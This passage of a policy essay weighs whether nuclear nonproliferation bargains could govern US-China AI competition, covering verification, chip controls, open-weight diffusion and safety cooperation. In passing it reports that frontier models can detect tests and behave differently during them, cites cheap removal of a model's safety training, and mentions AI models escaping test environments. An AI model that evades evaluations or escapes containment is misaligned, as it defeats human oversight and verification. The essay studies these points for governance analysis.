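Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, develop a similar approach for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Their expert report has contributors from several countries and does not state Chinese policy. They want a system centred on the United Nations that combines safety with equal access to AI. They argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. If that is right, the chip-based exchanges lose their main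 penalty, though the argument also suits China, which the controls are meant to restrain.

The UN already has parts of such a system. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list General Assembly resolutions on capacity building, a report on voluntary ways to pay for it, and the decision to create an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. On the day of the Norwegian-Finnish launch, the panel published a brief on losing control of AI. The panel can inform governments, but neither it nor the dialogue can inspect data centres.

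### Talks between the two leaders

The United States has been willing to discuss AI directly with China. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not think the two countries would be having these discussions if China were ahead. He expected to put American practices and values into any safeguards and "then roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

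In November, Bessent said the new US-China AI dialogue will give each side a direct channel for warning the other about serious AI incidents. He also expects the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping AI under human control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As with the locks for nuclear weapons, each country benefits if the other's systems are safer, so neither has much to withdraw if the other breaks its word.

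After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This is the closest the two governments have come in public discussions to giving up a dangerous use of AI. Both leaders made the same promise, so it was not given in exchange for technology. VOA notes that the promise appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, and no one has said how either country would check it.

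By officials' accounts, the dialogue has not covered advanced chips, the most obvious thing for Washington to trade. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of these chips to China. But it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, and neither government has announced any limit on Chinese frontier AI in return.

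## How AI differs from nuclear technology, and what that does to the bargain

AI proposals that make access conditional on controls borrow from an arrangement built around uranium, which is heavy, leaves traces and has few uses. A trained AI model, however, is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A September 2026 critique of the nuclear comparison in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval ran in Russian, argues that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI, that states control nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that AI is entering almost every industry.

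Some of these differences make it harder to find something safe to share, or to withdraw it once shared. Others make it harder to check what a rival is doing. AI also spreads quickly, which reduces what a leader can ask for in return.

### Telling civilian uses from dangerous ones

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to two properties to explain why governments manage to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, which exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest to reach when a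 technology has both problems.

Civilian and military uranium enrichment are also somewhat hard to tell apart, since the same centrifuges serve both purposes. But inspectors can use environmental samples to determine how far a plant has enriched its uranium without learning much about the rest of the country's economy.

AI has both of the problems Vaynman and Volpe describe, in a severe form. If an inspector wanted to know whether a company was training a model to design medicines or nerve agents, the chips, the electricity and most of the code could be identical in either case. The inspector would have to examine the training data and the model itself, in a building that might also store bank records and host military work.

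AI has fewer separate branches than nuclear technology that a leader could share as part of the bargain. Nuclear suppliers could equip a cancer clinic without sharing enrichment technology. A leader in AI could likewise share a system that reads X-rays or predicts floods without teaching a rival much about frontier models, but rivals mostly want the general-purpose systems.

An agreement could avoid the problem by limiting the size of all training runs, so that nobody would have to establish what a run was for. This is one attraction of the computing thresholds in Belfield's plan and others. Such limits restrict who can build a frontier model, but they do little about changes to an existing one, which can be too small for any plausible threshold to catch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples,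 for less than $0.20. The method worked both on a downloadable model and on one available only online.

### Taking back what was shared

Italy and Japan took suppliers' conditions seriously in 1975 because their reactors would keep needing fuel. Some of the goods an AI leader could offer would give it far more of this continuing influence than others.

| What the leader provides | What it can do after a breach | What the recipient learns about building frontier AI | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
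|---|---|---|---|
| Online access to a model | Switch it off at once | Little, unless it trains its own model on the answers | Electricity from a reactor across the border |
| Chips | Refuse replacements and newer types | A good deal, if it trains models on them | A reactor with some fuel in store |
| Model weights | Withhold later versions | Something, from studying and modifying a finished system | None |
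| Training for engineers | Stop further courses | The most | Fellowships and university places |

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They have no nuclear counterpart because copying them costs almost nothing. A supplier that ships a tonne of reactor fuel has one tonne less, and the buyer will eventually use it up. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor their use.

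Chips are closer to reactors in that they take up space, use a lot of power and become outdated, but they are easy to smuggle. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips over about eight months.

A cut-off also hurts less if the recipient can do without the newest systems. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A farm ministry that lost access to a frontier model could probably find an adequate substitute cheaply within a year or two. A government trying to compete at the frontier would have no such substitute, so a cut-off would do the most harm to the countries that the bargain most needs to restrain. Those countries also have the strongest reason to build their own supply before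 agreeing to any bargain.

For now, many governments depend on foreign providers for computing power. According to a 2024 count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the processors that AI uses. The United States and China together had 49 such cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that simply restricting access to models pushes users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. Gomes proposes instead to build checks into chips, so that a chip can prove what it is running and block unauthorised work. Governments could then let model weights spread and still keep some control over their use, which would partly solve the problem of recall. Gomes accepts that chips already in use, which lack these features, would be a difficulty during the transition.

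### What inspectors could count

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The ratings take account of how complex a tool would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

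- A database of public information (high feasibility). The IAEA's system searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates itself twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard what it finds. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and hardware shipments, without anyone's permission.
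- Voluntary reporting (medium). Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks. They could add incidents, audits and detailed test results, but only if they chose to.
- An itemised inventory (low). Nuclear plants list all the material they hold. Data centre operators could submit a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, but this would require an authority with the power to demand it.

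This ranking is almost the reverse of what a knowledge-sharing bargain needs. A leader could not learn from a database of announcements whether a laggard had stopped its research. An inventory of chips would help much more, but it has the lowest rating of the three. Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgements about the near future. The inventory is rated low mainly because no authority exists to require one, not because chips are especially hard to count.

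Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more optimistic about hardware. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

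The comparison is uneven because it sets two companies against the number of countries that have the bomb. A fairer comparison would be with the dozen or so countries that can enrich uranium, and the chip supply would still be more concentrated. That advantage may not last, because China is building its own chip industry and has more reason to do so the more the United States uses the bottleneck against it.

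Inspectors would be looking for training runs that reach 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's threshold for scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. A developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach the threshold in 100 days. If the smuggled chips cost $30,000 each, the network that the Justice Department broke up moved about 5,300, which could complete the same run in roughly a year and a half.

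The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium does not have to change, because the physics of a bomb stays the same. But the number of chips that matters falls as AI developers find more efficient methods. If they needed a third as much computing power each year for the same result, 29,000 chips would become about 3,200 after two years. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller quantities of hardware, or accept that they could no longer monitor who develops capabilities that were once at the frontier.

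Brundage calls the remaining difficulty the "last mile" problem. Inspectors might be able to follow the ten largest data centres or the ten most capable models, but not the top thousand. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing automated research. The nuclear equivalent is a government's decision to turn its enriched uranium into a weapon, which is harder to detect than the enrichment.

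There may also be much less time to react than the year or so the 2015 Iran deal was meant to provide. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, while others might take months, and says that nobody yet knows. A new frontier training run takes a long time, but switching an existing data centre from serving customers to secret research could be very quick, and the inventory would look the same afterwards.

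### When companies own the technology

A government that offered to share AI would not own most of what it was offering. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, with the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release their models. Critics of the nuclear comparison often point to the role of non-state developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds this objection in several critiques, including *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

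In Stafford and Trager's game, the state that loses by sharing also benefits from the rival's restraint. A company that gave its research to a foreign competitor would bear most of the loss, while everyone would benefit from a calmer rivalry, so it would presumably want compensation. A company can also undo the bargain by accident if it publishes a model's weights, because this gives away what its government was holding back to trade for the rival's restraint.

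Commercial secrecy also makes inspection harder. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and noted that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect proprietary information. This conflict between detection and disclosure, which Vaynman and Volpe describe, helped leave the treaty without inspectors.

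Private companies took part in the nuclear bargain too. American firms sold reactors abroad, on terms that Washington controlled through agreements and export licences. Washington can control AI chips in the same way, and could do the same for models. But while it can use a licence to stop a company from sharing technology, it can't use one to make the company hand over its best research or explain it properly to a rival's engineers. The bargain's limits on sharing are therefore much easier to apply to private firms than its commitments to share.

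In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Christopher David LaRoche and the podcast host Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that cannot direct its own AI developers can promise little to other governments.

### Whether an agency could keep up

International agreements tend to change slowly. The IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to produce the Additional Protocol. Wasil and colleagues describe a worse case, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. An AI agreement with the same rule could end up restricting chips and methods that are several years out of date.

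A treaty could let technical staff revise its thresholds without a new negotiation, but rival powers would be reluctant to let an outside body redefine what they had given up.

Inspectors also have to understand what they are inspecting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this is becoming harder with frontier models, because some can detect a test and behave differently during it. Nuclear material does not pose this problem, since measuring plutonium does not change its mass. Full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem for AI inspectors.

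Brundage hopes that more capable AI will provide better auditors, but says nobody knows how far that can go. Both sides in a bargain would have to trust the auditing system, and each would have good reason to suspect one built by the other. Checks on hardware and electricity use avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a model behaves.

### How far apart the competitors are

Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader, and on the leader's control over what the laggard learns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Much of what a leader might promise to share could therefore soon be available for free.

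In the worked example, a unit of shared knowledge is worth 0.45 a period to the laggard. That comes to 9 in present value if the laggard would otherwise never get the knowledge. If a period is one month and the knowledge would spread anyway after four months, the leader is offering only four months of earlier access, which has a present value of about 1.7.

The leader also gives up less by sharing, because it would have lost its exclusive use of the knowledge anyway. But the laggard must still give up its own research, now for a reward about four fifths smaller. Gan's model, in which knowledge spreads without the leader's consent, supports the same conclusion.

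An open-weight model provides a finished system, but not the failed experiments, the training data or the skill of the people who made it. A leader could still offer those, but it is less certain that it could keep them secret in the meantime. Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, which found that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with wartime secrecy, rival AI teams would stay close behind.

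Free models also weaken any offer to countries that are not in the race. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A government that disliked Washington's terms for online access could download one instead. It would still need chips to run the model, which is another reason for a supplier to attach its conditions to hardware.

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in the models themselves. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, according to a Foreign Affairs essay on US-China competition. Epoch's 2025 data, which Gomes cites, instead count the large computing clusters in each country, with about three quarters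 in the United States and about 15 per cent in China.

None of these figures can go straight into Stafford and Trager's model, because it measures the gap in discoveries and has no set period length for converting months into discoveries. In the worked example, a state makes 0.4 discoveries a period, so a seven-month lag is about 2.8 discoveries if a period is one month and about 0.9 if it is three months. The bargain works at a gap of 2, but the leader breaks it at 3 and the laggard at 1. A seven-month lag could therefore put China either too far behind for a deal or too close.

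The model also gives both states the same chance of a discovery, which is hard to reconcile with a five- or sevenfold difference in computing power. Estimates based on released AI systems miss the unreleased ones, and part of the measured lag already reflects open publication and copying, which the model leaves out. Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not be enough, because nobody has estimated what a discovery is worth or how bad it would be to lose the race. The current figures are better evidence about diffusion, which appears fast enough to be a serious problem for the bargain.

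### Safety research that rivals could share

If most capability research is too dangerous to share, or loses its value too quickly, rivals might still exchange safety research. But much safety research also makes models more useful. For example, developers first trained language models with human feedback partly to make them follow people's intentions, and the method then helped turn those models into popular products. A rival that received a better version of the method would get a more capable system as well as a safer one.

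*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, compares types of safety research by these risks and finds that verification and shared protocols are the most promising areas for cooperation. Verification research might show how to prove that a data centre ran only the work its owner declared, and a protocol might set out how to report an incident. Neither requires one side to show the other how its best models work. Cooperating on tests for dangerous abilities is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone make one.

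Hatz notes a finding by Stafford and colleagues that investing in safety can raise overall risk if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. The finding comes from a model of a race, and an agreement that also limited deployment might avoid this effect.

Political suspicion may be a larger obstacle than the technical risks. *MAD problem*, an article on American and Chinese attitudes to AI talks, reports that some people in China see sharing safety data as a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. It also reports, citing people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, that the United States sent security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

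If that account is right, China offered only to talk in exchange for technology, which is much less than the restraint the laggard offers in Stafford and Trager's game. Washington did not agree. The episode fits the nuclear evidence that safety help is hard to trade for anything else.

Verification research is a partial exception, because it could make a later bargain possible. Two governments could jointly develop a way to check data centres before either had promised anything, and they would then at least know which violations of an agreement they could detect.

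### What the nuclear comparison can establish

Hatz examined how researchers use the nuclear comparison and found that several uses do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Researchers can borrow its concepts to describe a rivalry, identify policies that worked for uranium but would fail for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, serious people considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

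This is a reasonable defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would work. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the number of works mainly shows how popular the method is.

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They conclude that verification is essential. The IAEA and the chemical weapons treaty provide for inspections, but the biological weapons ban has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The nuclear and chemical agencies also help members with peaceful uses, which Wasil and colleagues see as an incentive to take part. The bargain depends on states joining because of this help, but the case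 summaries do not show that any did.

All five agreements also ran into violations or obstruction, often by a major power. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after inspectors found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council penalty for breaking an AI agreement between them. Inspections might still be useful, because each side could respond to a breach by resuming its own research.

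Brundage also points out that few people seriously doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, and the country was bombed anyway. Even with reliable facts, governments still have to decide what to do about a state that will not follow the rules. Brundage still favours an agency, partly because most governments share some basic aims, such as preventing AI from going out of control or helping terrorists make biological weapons.

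The *Foreign Affairs* critique questions how much the nuclear nonproliferation regime achieved. By its account, American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons, cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and a return to democracy changed policy in Argentina and Brazil. It argues that the regime could do little about governments that were determined to build a bomb and could withstand the pressure. This usefully corrects the idea that the treaty alone prevented proliferation, although the essay also oversimplifies. It says Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq's largest enrichment effort came after the 1981 raid.

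The same essay notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn a theoretical danger into political action. It also warns, according to Digi24's Romanian report *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments are unlikely to create lasting pressure on their own. Hatz describes a different missing condition, citing a study by Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no similar shared understanding about AI.

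A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI only if AI shares the features that produced the original result. Fuel supply gave Canada and the United States influence over Japan because Japan needed regular deliveries, had few other sources, and faced suppliers that were tightening their terms together. Downloaded models share none of these features. Customers who rent computing power do depend on continued supply and, for now, have fairly few other sources, but their suppliers are not tightening terms together as long as American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers.

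Other precedents would suggest different expectations for AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* recommends comparing advanced AI with earlier information technologies. Encryption software is one example. The United States restricted its export, but the restrictions grew harder to maintain as the software spread over the internet, and the government relaxed most of them around 2000.
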